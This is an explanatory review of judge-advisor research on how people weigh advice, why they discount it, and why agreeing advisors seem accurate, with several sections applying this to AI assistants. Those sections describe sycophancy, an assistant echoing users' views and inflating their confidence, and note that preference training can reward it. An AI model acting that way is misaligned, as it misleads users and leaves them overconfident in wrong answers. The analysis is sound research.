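# Why people choose advisors who agree with them, and what that implies for AI assistants

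## How advice experiments work

Most research on how people use advice relies on one kind of laboratory task, the judge-advisor experiment. For example, a participant in the role of judge estimates that a historical event happened in 1950. An advisor then suggests 1970. The judge, who is free to ignore the advice, gives a final answer of 1956. Psychologists have run versions of this experiment since the 1990s, at first with people or simple computer programs as advisors and more recently with AI assistants.

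The judge in this trial moved 6 years towards an advisor who stood 20 years away. Researchers express the move as a share of the distance and call it the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In this example, the score is (1956 − 1950) / (1970 − 1950) = 6/20 = 0.3. A judge who sticks to 1950 scores 0, one who weights both opinions equally and answers 1960 scores 0.5, and one who adopts 1970 scores 1.

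Values outside this range are possible. A judge who hears 1970 and moves away from it to 1946 scores −0.2, and one who overshoots to 1974 scores 1.2. Such scores are rare. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that over 95% of final answers fell between the first answer and the advice. Researchers typically reset scores outside the range to 0 or 1, according to *General method*, a chapter of a University of Oxford thesis that describes the design in detail. This loses some information, since a judge who moves away from the advice then gets the same score as one who ignores it.

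If the advisor also says 1950, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the measure is undefined, so researchers discard the trial. This usually matters little, but it is a problem for studying agreeable advisors, because the discarded trials are the ones on which the advisor agreed completely. Near-agreement also distorts the measure. If the advice is 1951, a shift of one year counts as adopting the advice in full. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment in which people made forecasts with help from AI, therefore reports two figures. The first is the usual weight of advice, which averaged 0.38 for an "enterprise" AI system. The second is a regression estimate that gives more weight to rounds with a wide gap between forecast and advice.

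### Where the design came from and how it varies

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the roles of judge and advisor in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, research on group decisions had mostly looked at groups of equals, while research on individual decisions had left other people out. Neither approach fits a patient consulting a doctor or a manager consulting an outside expert, where one person (the advisor) offers an opinion and the other (the judge) has to decide and answer for the result. Sniezek and Buckley wanted studies that "represent the social aspect of many important decision making situations" (quoted in Chang, 2014, *Is It Best to Have It All*).

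Much of the later work kept the roles and dropped most of the social aspect. Yaniv's first study is typical. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 events from the previous three centuries. They then saw each question again, with their own answer next to that of an advisor identified only by a letter, and gave a final answer. The computer drew the advisor's answer at random from 50 that other students had given earlier. The judges earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well.

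Other experiments ask for a choice between two options. In the "dots task" of the Oxford thesis, two boxes of dots appear for 300 milliseconds, and the judge says which box holds more and how sure he or she is. The software keeps adjusting the difficulty so that judges get about 71% of their first answers right, which leaves everyone similar room for help. The formula above doesn't work here because a choice between left and right has no distance to divide by. Researchers can count how often the final decision matches the advice, but Treffenstädt points out that this measure is coarse unless there are many trials. The thesis instead measures how far the judge's confidence shifts toward the advice. This captures the effect of agreement, since a judge who leans left and hears "left" can become surer. But agreement has less room to shift confidence than disagreement does. On a scale that runs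 to 55 on each side, a judge who starts at 42 can move only 13 points toward an agreeing advisor but up to 97 points toward a disagreeing one, so *General method* caps the larger shifts to make the two comparable.

The procedure needs little change to study advice from AI. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, predicted which of two outcomes was correct, rated their confidence on a 7-point scale, saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again.

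Experimenters can use live advisors, recycled answers from earlier participants, or a program. A program gives the most control. The experimenter can set both how often the advisor is right and its agreement rate, meaning how often its answer matches the judge's first answer. But a program removes the relationship between advisor and judge. Treffenstädt notes that even in studies with live advisors, the advisors usually wrote their advice in another room and could not react to what the judge did with it. *General method* adds that real advice tends to come with reasons and discussion, and that many of the questions people bring to an advisor, such as whether to do a postgraduate degree, have no answer anyone could look up.

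Designs also differ in whether judges learn the correct answer, which is called outcome feedback. Yaniv's students never did. In the "dates task" of the Oxford thesis, some participants saw a gold star mark the true year on a timeline, and could compare it with their own marker and the advisor's. Without such feedback, judges have no direct way to tell whether an advisor is accurate.

The last difference between experiments is whether the judge can choose to get advice. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 studies and found that participants in most laboratory experiments receive advice whether they want it or not. About 69% of the studies dealt with how people use advice and only 29% with how they seek it. Much of the work on seeking advice consists of field studies of organisations, which typically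 ask managers to recall whom they consulted. There is therefore much less controlled evidence on how people choose advisors than on how they use the advice they get.

### Why a second opinion helps

An advisor who is no better informed than the person asking can still improve an estimate, because an overestimate and an underestimate partly cancel when averaged. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives an example in which the true value is 100 and two people guess 110 and 80. Their errors are 10 and 20, so picking one guess at random gives an expected error of 15. The average of the guesses is 95, which is off by 5.

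In Yaniv's sample question, a judge estimates that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and an advisor says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge's answer is 36 years too late and the advisor's is 39 years too early. The average of the two answers is 1867.5, which is only a year and a half off because the errors nearly cancel.

Errors cancel only when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. In Herzog and Hertwig's example, the true value is 100 and the first person guesses 110. If the second person guesses 120 instead of 80, the average is 115 and the error is 15, no better on average than picking one of the two guesses at random. When the errors fall on opposite sides, even poor advice can help. With the same first answer of 110, averaging reduces the judge's error for any advice between 70 and 100, so the advisor can miss by almost three times as much as the judge.

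Two opinions are more likely to err on opposite sides of the truth when they are more independent. Advice is independent if the advisor formed it without knowing the judge's opinion and does not share the judge's errors. Herzog and Hertwig had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events and compared two ways of getting a second estimate. When students answered the same question again, their two answers fell on opposite sides of the truth 7.9% of the time, and averaging them reduced the error by a negligible 0.3 percentage points. When the second answer came from another student chosen at random, the two answers fell on opposite sides 17.6% of the time, and averaging reduced the error by 7.1 points. Even then, most pairs of answers erred in the same direction.

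Suppose the judge and advisor are equally accurate and neither tends to answer too high or too low. Their errors then have the same variance (the average squared error). If the correlation between their errors is r, averaging their answers multiplies that variance by (1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are independent (r = 0), but the second opinion adds nothing when the errors are identical (r = 1).

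Giving advice the same weight as one's own estimate is best only when the judge and advisor are equally accurate. In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) work out the best weight for advice when errors are independent and centred on the truth. It is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the judge's and the advisor's error variances. This gives 0.5 when the variances are equal and 0.75 when the judge's is three times the advisor's. If both variances are finite and above zero, the best weight is always between 0 and 1, so in theory even an expert should shift slightly towards a novice's estimate. In practice judges have to guess at the difference in ability, and Bednarik and Schultze show that a plain average does better if the difference is small and the guess is poor. Researchers therefore use 0.5 as the benchmark when the judge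 and advisor come from the same population. Most people give advice less weight than this, a habit called egocentric discounting.

Yaniv's later experiments come close to a direct test of why independence matters. In one, the computer gave judges other people's real answers, selected to be near the judge's own, further away or far off. The judges' average error fell from 50.1 years to 40.2. In another, the computer made up the advice by adding or subtracting between 15 and 75 years from the judge's own answer. Average error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4. These judges still shifted towards the advice, but it contained no new information and pointed away from the truth as often as towards it.

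### Weighing, trusting and choosing

How far advice moves a judge, how much the judge trusts the advisor, and which advisor the judge would pick differ too often to be treated as one measure. Researchers nonetheless commonly use the first, known as the weight of advice, to measure trust. Another chapter of the Oxford thesis, *Psychology of advisor choice*, sets out the argument for doing so, which is that a judge who wants to be right will take more from a trusted advisor. This is reasonable as a first approximation.

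Research on AI advice distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance is what people do with the advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who had received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found a similar gap between trust and reliance in interviews with students, who found their human instructors more credible but relied more on AI, apparently because asking a machine was socially easier.

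*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out another weakness of counting how often people follow advice, which is that the count doesn't separate people who were persuaded from people who already agreed with the system. An assistant that mostly repeats what its users think would therefore score very well.

People can also like advice that doesn't change their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a decision about donating money with an AI system or another person, or got no advice. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but their donations did not differ across the conditions.

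An experiment has to offer a choice to find out whom a judge would pick. In one version of the dots task, participants got to know two advisors over 60 trials, and over the next 60 they could click on the one they wanted to hear from. The pick rate is the share of choices that went to a given advisor. It measures the strength of a preference only roughly, because the same liking may produce more clicks in one person than in another, but it can show a preference even when the weight of advice cannot be calculated. For example, if an advisor says 1950 whenever the judge does, the judge never changes the estimate and the weight of advice is undefined, but the judge may still ask for that advisor every time.

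Of these measures, only the pick rate captures selection, meaning which advisors people consult in the first place. For AI assistants, selection can also change the advisor itself. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, affirm or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. A sycophantic assistant's advice depends partly on what the user already thinks, so it loses some of the independence that makes a second opinion useful. Preference training adjusts a model to produce responses that people rate higher or choose over others. A person comparing two responses is in effect choosing between two advisors. If the people making these comparisons tend to pick the one that agrees with them, the training can make the assistant more agreeable for everyone who uses it.

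## How much weight people give to advice

In a typical advice experiment, people move their estimates about a third of the way towards the advisor's, well short of the halfway point that an equal average would give. Researchers have found this egocentric discounting repeatedly since the 1990s but still disagree about what causes it.

### The early experiments and the meta-analysis

In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) gave participants a low, medium or high level of training in estimating a quantity from a set of cues. In the test session, participants could use advice but no longer got feedback, and they shifted their estimates about 20% to 30% towards the advice. They gave more weight to advisors with more experience than themselves, but even well-trained participants gave some weight to novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely. Experienced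 participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, apparently to share responsibility for a possible mistake.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked students for the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea scrolls. The students learned the correct date after each final answer, so they could track how good the advice was. They gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but they discounted both. Advisors acquired reputations quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

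When Yaniv repeated the procedure without showing the correct dates, the mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 judges averaged below 0.5. The advisors were slightly more accurate than the judges. Their mean error was 49.6 years, compared with 56.1 years for the judges.

Although these judges discounted the advice, they got most of its benefit by giving it some weight. Their mean error fell from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv worked out the weight that would have served each judge best on each question, and it averaged 0.44, compared with the 0.27 they actually gave. He then recalculated the final answers as if every judge had given the advice 0.17 more weight. The error fell by only another 1.1 years among the more knowledgeable half and 2.6 years among the rest, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

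*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey et al., 2023) is the largest summary of this work, combining 346 effects from 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The mean weight of advice was 0.39. The judge's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. Only what judges had heard about the advisor predicted the weight independently of the other characteristics. Judges moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it described the advisor as good.

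The benchmark of one half applies to advice from peers, and an expert's advice can deserve much more weight. People who give experts 48% may therefore be discounting them at least as heavily as they discount peers. Advisors who were described unfavorably received only five percentage points less weight than those described neutrally. Judges seem to be almost as wary of an unknown advisor as of one they have reason to doubt.

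The true average is probably below 0.39, because Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights on advice were missing from the published record, and because resetting negative scores to zero pushes the mean up. The weight also depends on the type of question. When advisors were described neutrally, judges moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings and forecasts.

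Nearly all of these experiments involved small rewards and an anonymous advisor. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, looked for the same pattern in a Norwegian television game show where contestants could win up to about $10,000. Contestants estimated quantities such as how far a cow walks in 24 hours. At three points of their choosing, they could consult family and friends, a group of celebrities or the average answer of viewers from their home town. Across 147 pieces of advice, contestants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.58.

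This is well above the laboratory average, but it doesn't show that high stakes stop people from discounting advice. Contestants decided when to ask, so they probably asked when they felt unsure. The advice also came from several people. Someone who weighted every opinion equally would give the joint estimate of three friends a weight of 0.75, and the average of hundreds of viewers nearly all the weight. By that standard, the contestants still favoured their own opinions. Their estimates hardly improved after the advice, and averaging would have improved them only slightly more.

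### What the average hides

Few judges move 39% of the way towards the advice each time, even when the mean weight is 0.39. Suppose that out of ten judges, four ignore the advice, two adopt it outright and four go exactly halfway. Their mean weight is 0.4, although none of them moved 40% of the way.

Soll and Larrick (2009) found that the weights people give to advice cluster around 0, where they keep their own answer, around 1, where they adopt the advisor's, and around a point somewhere in between. In their experiments, people chose one of the two answers in close to half of all cases, averaged them roughly equally in only about a fifth, and combined them with unequal weights in the rest. Yaniv's data have a similar spread. Of the 450 answers in his first study, 58% had a weight of about 0.3 or less, 22% had a weight of about 0.7 or more, and only 20% fell in the middle.

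Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, describe a statistical model that treats advice-taking as two steps. The judge first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only a judge who compromises goes on to decide how far to move. The expected weight of advice is then

expected weight = P(adopt) + P(compromise) × average weight when compromising

In the ten-judge example, this is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. This dual-hurdle model lets researchers examine which step an influence acts on. For instance, a warning about an advisor could lower the mean because more people reject the advice or because the same number of people move less far toward it.

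Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied this kind of model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare. This is compatible with the claim that few people average, because "compromise" here covers every weight between 0 and 1, including a token shift of 5%. Soll and Larrick's figures also put about half of all cases in that range, but people seldom split the difference equally. Responses also varied widely between studies and between participants, and in some studies more judges declined the advice than compromised.

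A judge who picks one answer gives up the benefit of averaging. Picking does better than averaging only if the two answers differ a good deal in quality and the judge can reliably tell which is closer to the truth.

### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons behind their own answer and can only guess at the advisor's, so their own answer feels better supported. If so, people who know more about the subject should discount advice more, because they can recall more evidence for their own view. The more knowledgeable half of his judges did discount it more, giving advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less knowledgeable half.

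Another explanation is that people think they are better at the task than others. Yaniv doubted this because it doesn't readily explain why people respond to the quality of the advice and to the limits of their own knowledge. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested both explanations and concluded that neither adequately accounts for the extra weight people give themselves. Participants averaged when they combined other people's estimates, so they evidently knew how to average, but they often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates, even though the feedback about past accuracy was identical.

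Liberman, Minson and colleagues, in *Naïve realism and capturing the "wisdom of dyads"*, proposed a variant of the superiority account in which people believe that they see matters objectively, so anyone who disagrees must be biased. They need not also think themselves cleverer than others. In the first study, 41 pairs of participants gave their views on ten political issues and estimated what share of their peers would answer yes to each. They then exchanged views and estimates with their partner and revised their estimates. On average they moved 28.6% of the distance to the partner's estimate, and they rated their own estimates as more objective than the partner's.

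About half of the pairs rated the objectivity of both sets of estimates before revising, and the others did so afterwards. Those who rated first gave their partner's estimates more weight and saw a smaller gap between their own objectivity and their partner's. This is some of the better evidence for any of the explanations, because the experimenters changed the supposed cause and the weight changed with it. However, considering what lay behind a partner's estimate also means spending longer thinking about it, which alone might increase its weight.

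Anchoring is a simpler explanation. People who start from a number tend to adjust too little from it, even when the number is arbitrary, and a judge always starts from his or her own first answer. The contrast that Soll and Mannes found fits, since a person who combines two strangers' estimates has no number of their own. But Liberman and colleagues point to work by Harvey and Harries (2004) in which people's earlier judgements kept their influence for longer than anchors usually do. Anchoring also predicts that judges will move part of the way towards the advice, so it does little to explain why many don't move at all or adopt the advice outright.

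The remaining explanation is that discounting advice is sensible caution. Outside the laboratory, advisors can be careless or gain from misleading people, whereas people's own judgement at least serves their own interests. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the Oxford thesis, argues that evolution and culture may have left people with a default preference for their own information. They would then bring this preference into experiments where nobody is trying to deceive them and following it costs them money.

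The chapter tests part of this argument with two advisors who produced advice in the same way. Participants heard that one would give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to steer them away from the correct answer. They rated the honesty of each piece of advice before giving a final answer. Suspicion of the advisor reduced the weight participants gave to advice even when they rated it as honest, from 0.67 for the trustworthy advisor to 0.48 for the suspect one.

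This experiment had only 17 usable participants, though it replicated an earlier study of the same design. It shows that people become more cautious when they have a reason to, but not that caution explains why they discount advice from a fellow student who has no motive to lie. Even the weight of 0.67 may have been too low. The advice missed the true date by about 8 years on average, and the participants' first answers missed it by about 19. Those figures would justify a weight of roughly 0.85 if the two sets of errors were independent of each other and each averaged zero.

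The four explanations are compatible. A judge could easily start from their own estimate, remember the reasons for it and wonder whether the advisor took any care, all at the same time. No experiment has yet measured how much of the discounting each explanation accounts for.

### How distance changes the effect of advice

The table shows how the distance between the advice and the judge's answer affected the weight of advice in Yaniv's second study, which used other people's real estimates as advice. The shift in years is approximate because it is the mean distance multiplied by the mean weight.

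| | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of advice from first answer | 24 years | 50 years | 94 years |
| Weight, more knowledgeable judges | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Approximate shift | 8 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| Weight, less knowledgeable judges | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Approximate shift | 11 years | 27 years | 46 years |

The more knowledgeable judges gave far-off advice about half the weight of near advice, but far-off advice still moved their answers about twice as far. Yaniv suggests that someone who knows the subject thinks an advisor with a very different answer must be wrong, while someone who knows little suspects that the mistake is their own. Among the less knowledgeable judges, the weight did not fall with distance in this study, but it fell somewhat in another, in which the computer made up the advice.

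Three categories of distance are too coarse to show what happens when advice almost matches the judge's answer. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, therefore varied the distance between advice and estimate in small steps. Their 27 students estimated how far apart European capitals are and then received advice. The advice supposedly came from a skilled advisor, but a program generated it by raising or lowering each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%.

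The weight of advice was low when the advice was very close to the judge's own answer, rose steeply as the gap widened and then slowly declined. At the closest distance, judges kept their first answer in about 80% of cases. Schultze and colleagues propose that people treat a small range around their own answer as practically the same, so a judge who says 1,000 kilometres and hears 1,050 would see nothing to correct. The absolute shift kept growing up to the maximum distance of 75%. This counts against social judgment theory, an older theory that Yaniv had drawn on, which predicts that very distant messages move people less in absolute terms than moderately distant ones. A second experiment, in which students estimated the calories in foods, gave the same results.

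The weight of advice does not measure changes in confidence. Judges rated their confidence before and after receiving advice, and it rose most when the advice was closest to their own answer. In the first experiment, the gain disappeared once the advice was more than about 35% to 40% away. The program had calculated the "advice" from the judge's own estimate, so the agreement contained no information about the true distance. The gain would have been reasonable if two people had reached the same answer independently, since each would then have more reason to believe it.

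*The Bad Thing About Good Advice* examines the same effect by measuring how advice changes the probabilities people assign to all possible answers. When a good advisor largely agreed with participants, the participants' best guesses and accuracy barely changed, but their confidence rose significantly. Most people are already overconfident, so such advice can leave them worse calibrated. The finding also means that people use agreeing advice more than the standard measure suggests. An advisor who always agrees could have a weight of advice near zero and still make a judge much too sure of a wrong answer.

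In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky showed students two, four or eight other people's estimates of a historical date. The students tended to give weight to the estimates near their own and to ignore the furthest ones, which removed the advice most likely to correct an error. Ignoring the estimates furthest from the group as a whole can be a good policy, because those are more likely to be mistakes. The advice still made the students a good deal more accurate, but less than it could have.

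### Advice from machines

Most of these results come from studies in which participants believed the advice came from another person. Research on advice from computer programs developed over the same period. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants combined their own forecast with a statistical one, giving their own about twice as much weight. That is a weight of advice of about a third, similar to the figure for human advisors.

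Later studies compared human and algorithmic advisors directly, and the results conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) reported algorithm aversion, meaning people are less willing to take advice from an algorithm than from a human. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the reverse, algorithm appreciation. The set-up seems to matter a good deal. For example, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly.

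The two-step model helps explain people's preference for advice from algorithms. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed Logg and colleagues' data, they found that participants were more likely to adopt advice outright if it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Those who compromised moved no further for an algorithm than for a person. Both findings held for experts as well as lay participants.

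Professionals can also give algorithms considerable weight. Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe a 2022 study by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners estimated the probability of cancer from patient descriptions, then saw a risk algorithm's estimate. The doctors gave the algorithm a mean weight of 0.54. However, the patients were hypothetical. The algorithm was also a validated medical tool, so a weight above one half may not have been too high.

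Experiments from 2026 with language models are consistent with the older findings. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* reports a mean weight of 0.38, almost the same as the 0.39 in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. The match is weak evidence, though, because the weight depends heavily on the task and on what people believe about the advisor. People can also rely on a language model far too much, as participants did in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

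Whether these explanations apply to AI assistants is less clear. Language models can give reasons with their answers, so if people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, they should discount an assistant's advice less than a number given without explanation. Many users also ask before they have formed an opinion, so they have no first answer to defend, and researchers can't calculate a weight of advice without one.

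When users do state an opinion first, a sycophantic assistant shifts its answer towards theirs. According to the distance results, advice close to a person's own opinion changes their mind least and raises their confidence most. A low weight of advice would therefore be a poor measure of how much the assistant had affected them.

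## Why agreement looks like accuracy

People often have to judge an advisor without ever learning the right answer. A patient doesn't find out how the other treatment would have gone, and a manager never sees how the rejected candidate would have done the job. But people can compare an advisor's opinions with their own. This is a sensible test if the advisor formed those opinions independently, because accurate people agree with each other more often than inaccurate people do. It fails if the advisor copies the opinions of the person being advised or makes the same mistakes.

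### Agreement between independent people

Suppose each question has two possible answers, such as left or right in the dots task. The judge is right with probability a and the advisor with probability b. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability ab and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Two people who are both wrong must also agree, since there is only one wrong answer to give. The agreement rate is therefore

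A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate advisor on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions. The same judge will agree with a 60%-accurate advisor on 54%.

The formula can also be written as A = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)b. If a is above one half, 2a − 1 is positive, so agreement rises linearly with the advisor's accuracy. Any judge who does better than guessing can therefore rank independent advisors by counting agreements, without learning any of the correct answers. A judge who does worse than guessing would rank them in reverse order.

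However, agreement is a weak signal of accuracy. In the example, a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. For a judge who is right 55% of the time, the difference in agreement is only 2 points, which would take thousands of questions to detect reliably. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) also points out that people who treat the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy will underestimate that accuracy unless they are always right themselves. The 80%-accurate advisor in the example would seem to be right 62% of the time.

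### An advisor who repeats the judge's answer

Now suppose an advisor repeats the judge's answer 95% of the time, whether or not that answer is correct. This echo is right when it repeats a correct answer or departs from a wrong one, which happens on 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68% of questions. It is slightly less accurate than the judge and adds no information, but it agrees with the judge on 95% of questions, while the 80%-accurate advisor agrees on 62%. A judge who rates advisors by how often they agree will think the echo is far better.

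A careful judge could notice when an advisor agrees too often. Even a perfect independent advisor, with b = 1, disagrees whenever the judge makes a mistake, so it agrees only as often as the judge is right, which for this judge is 70% of the time. An advisor who keeps agreeing more often than that must be copying the judge or sharing the judge's errors. But the judge needs a fair number of questions to tell. Over ten questions, a perfect independent advisor would agree with this judge nine or more times about 15% of the time.

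To use this test, judges also need to know how accurate they are themselves. Solving the formula for the advisor's accuracy gives

b = (A − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

The table applies this to a judge who is right 70% of the time, first with the correct value of a and then with the value an overconfident judge might assume.

| Advisor | True accuracy | Agreement rate | Inferred accuracy if the judge assumes a = 0.70 | Inferred accuracy if the judge assumes a = 0.95 |
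|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, mediocre | 60% | 54% | 60% | 54% |
| Independent, good | 80% | 62% | 80% | 63% |
| Independent, perfect | 100% | 70% | 100% | 72% |
| Echo | 68% | 95% | 163% (impossible) | 100% |

The judge with a realistic view of their own accuracy gets an impossible accuracy estimate for the echo, and can conclude that it is not independent. The overconfident judge sees no sign of this, because the echo appears to be perfect. An advisor who really is perfect appears to this judge to be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

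These calculations assume that every question is equally hard. Suppose instead that half the questions are so easy that both people always get them right, and the other half so hard that both are guessing. Each is right 75% of the time, and they agree on 75% of questions, so the formula would put the advisor's accuracy at 100%. The ceiling still holds here, and in general as long as the judge does no worse than chance on every question. It fails on trick questions. If two people each have a 10% chance of getting a trick question right, they will agree on 82% of such questions without consulting each other.

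Agreement is more informative when there are many possible answers, because two independent people rarely make the same mistake. But people who read the same newspapers or reason in the same way may well make the same mistake. Jaquiery and Yeung note in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* that shared biases and deliberately tailored advice both lead people to trust an advisor more than the advisor's accuracy warrants.

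### How people judge advisors without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people use a refined version of this test, the agreement-in-confidence heuristic, which accounts for how sure they were of their own answer. If a judge is 95% sure and the advisor disagrees, the judge credits the advisor with a 5% chance of being right. If the judge is only 55% sure, the advisor gets 45%. When the advisor agrees, the credit equals the judge's own confidence. The judge averages these credits over many questions to estimate the advisor's accuracy.

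Under this rule, people use the answers they are surest of as a rough answer key. The rule still favours the echo. If the judge in the example is 70% sure of every answer, the echo gets an average credit of 68%, which happens to be its true accuracy. The good independent advisor gets only 55%, because it receives little credit for correcting the judge's mistakes.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea in three experiments using the dots task and computer-generated advisors. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. Every few blocks, participants rated the advisors on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness. The researchers combined these ratings into a single competence score and also measured how far each advisor shifted participants' confidence.

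In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors' answers were independent of the participants'. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. One advisor in each pair was well calibrated, saying "I'm sure" only when it was right. The more accurate advisors got higher ratings and had more influence on participants, and so did the well-calibrated ones. These effects didn't differ detectably between people with and without feedback. In the group without feedback, the effects on influence were significant, but the effects on ratings fell just short of significance. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of feedback.

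The second experiment, with another 46 participants, separated accuracy from agreement. Participants got about seven in ten first answers right. Two of the four advisors agreed with an average of 5.5 of those seven. One of them also agreed with 2.5 of the three wrong answers, so it agreed 80% of the time and was right 60% of the time. The other agreed with only 0.5 of the wrong answers, so it agreed 60% of the time and was right 80% of the time. Of the remaining two advisors, one scored 80% on both measures and the other scored 60% on both.

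Without feedback, participants rated advisors who tended to agree with them as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Agreement accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings. With feedback, accuracy accounted for about 20% and agreement for 6%. Even when participants could tell who was right, they still gave advisors some credit for agreeing with them. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people may value agreement for its own sake.

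In the group without feedback, accuracy had a small effect on influence, although participants' ratings did not reflect it. Agreement had a larger effect. Advisors who usually agreed with a participant were more influential even when they disagreed, so participants had learned something about the advisor and were not just dismissing individual pieces of unwelcome advice.

The third experiment tested the role of confidence directly. Its three advisors were each right 70% of the time and agreed with participants 58% of the time, so participants could not tell them apart just by counting agreements. When a participant's first answer was correct, the "bias-sharing" advisor agreed 80% of the time if the participant was very confident and 60% if the participant was unsure. The "anti-bias" advisor did the reverse, and the unbiased advisor agreed 70% of the time regardless of confidence.

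Among the 23 participants without feedback, the bias-sharing advisor got the highest ratings and had the most influence, as the heuristic predicts. Its lead was statistically significant over the unbiased advisor but not over the anti-bias advisor. The heuristic also predicts that the anti-bias advisor would do worst, but the unbiased advisor did. The evidence that people weight agreement by confidence is therefore weaker than the evidence that they respond to agreement at all.

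The 25 participants who received feedback showed nearly the opposite pattern, rating the anti-bias advisor significantly above the bias-sharing one. The two advisors were equally accurate, but the anti-bias advisor was more useful because it tended to confirm correct answers that participants were unsure of and might otherwise have abandoned. The bias-sharing advisor mostly confirmed answers they already felt sure of.

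### What happens in groups

Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated this way of learning in a larger group. Agents answered questions with two possible answers, consulted each other and adjusted their trust in whoever they had consulted. When the agents had no biases, they came to trust more accurate advisors more, even without feedback. Agents who were poor at the task were also poor at telling good advisors from bad ones, as the formula predicts for judges close to chance.

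The agents were then split into two groups that were equally good at reading the evidence. One group overestimated how often the answer was "A", and the other overestimated how often it was "B". Without feedback, agents came to trust members of their own group more than outsiders, because agents with the same bias agree more often. This preference was weaker when agents got feedback on the correct answers, and also when the evidence was stronger.

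In the last simulation, agents could also revise their biases. If they consulted partners at random, both groups soon lost their biases, even without feedback. The biases persisted when feedback was scarce and agents chose partners according to trust, because like-minded agents kept consulting and reassuring each other. This result depends on the assumption that agents seek out the advisors they trust. Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments did not test that assumption, because participants could not choose their advisors.

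### Agreement and overconfidence

The experiments on distance showed that agreement also makes people surer of their own answers. How much of that extra confidence is justified depends on whether the advisor is independent. Suppose a judge who is 70% sure hears an independent, 80%-accurate advisor agree. Both are right with probability 0.56 and both are wrong with probability 0.06, so the judge should now be 0.56/0.62, or 90%, sure. If the echo agrees instead, the judge should stay at 70%, because the echo would have agreed whether or not the answer was right.

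A judge who mistakes the echo for the good advisor will go from 70% to 90% confidence without any new evidence. If the judge asks three times and counts each agreement as a separate opinion, confidence will rise to 99%, though the answer still has a 70% chance of being right.

People do seem to make this kind of mistake. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked people to estimate the calories in various foods, then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Some sets of opinions were independent, while others were interdependent and so agreed more closely. Participants were more accurate after seeing independent opinions but more confident after seeing interdependent ones. Yaniv et al. (2008) report in a conference abstract on the work that participants knew on each trial how the opinions had been sampled.

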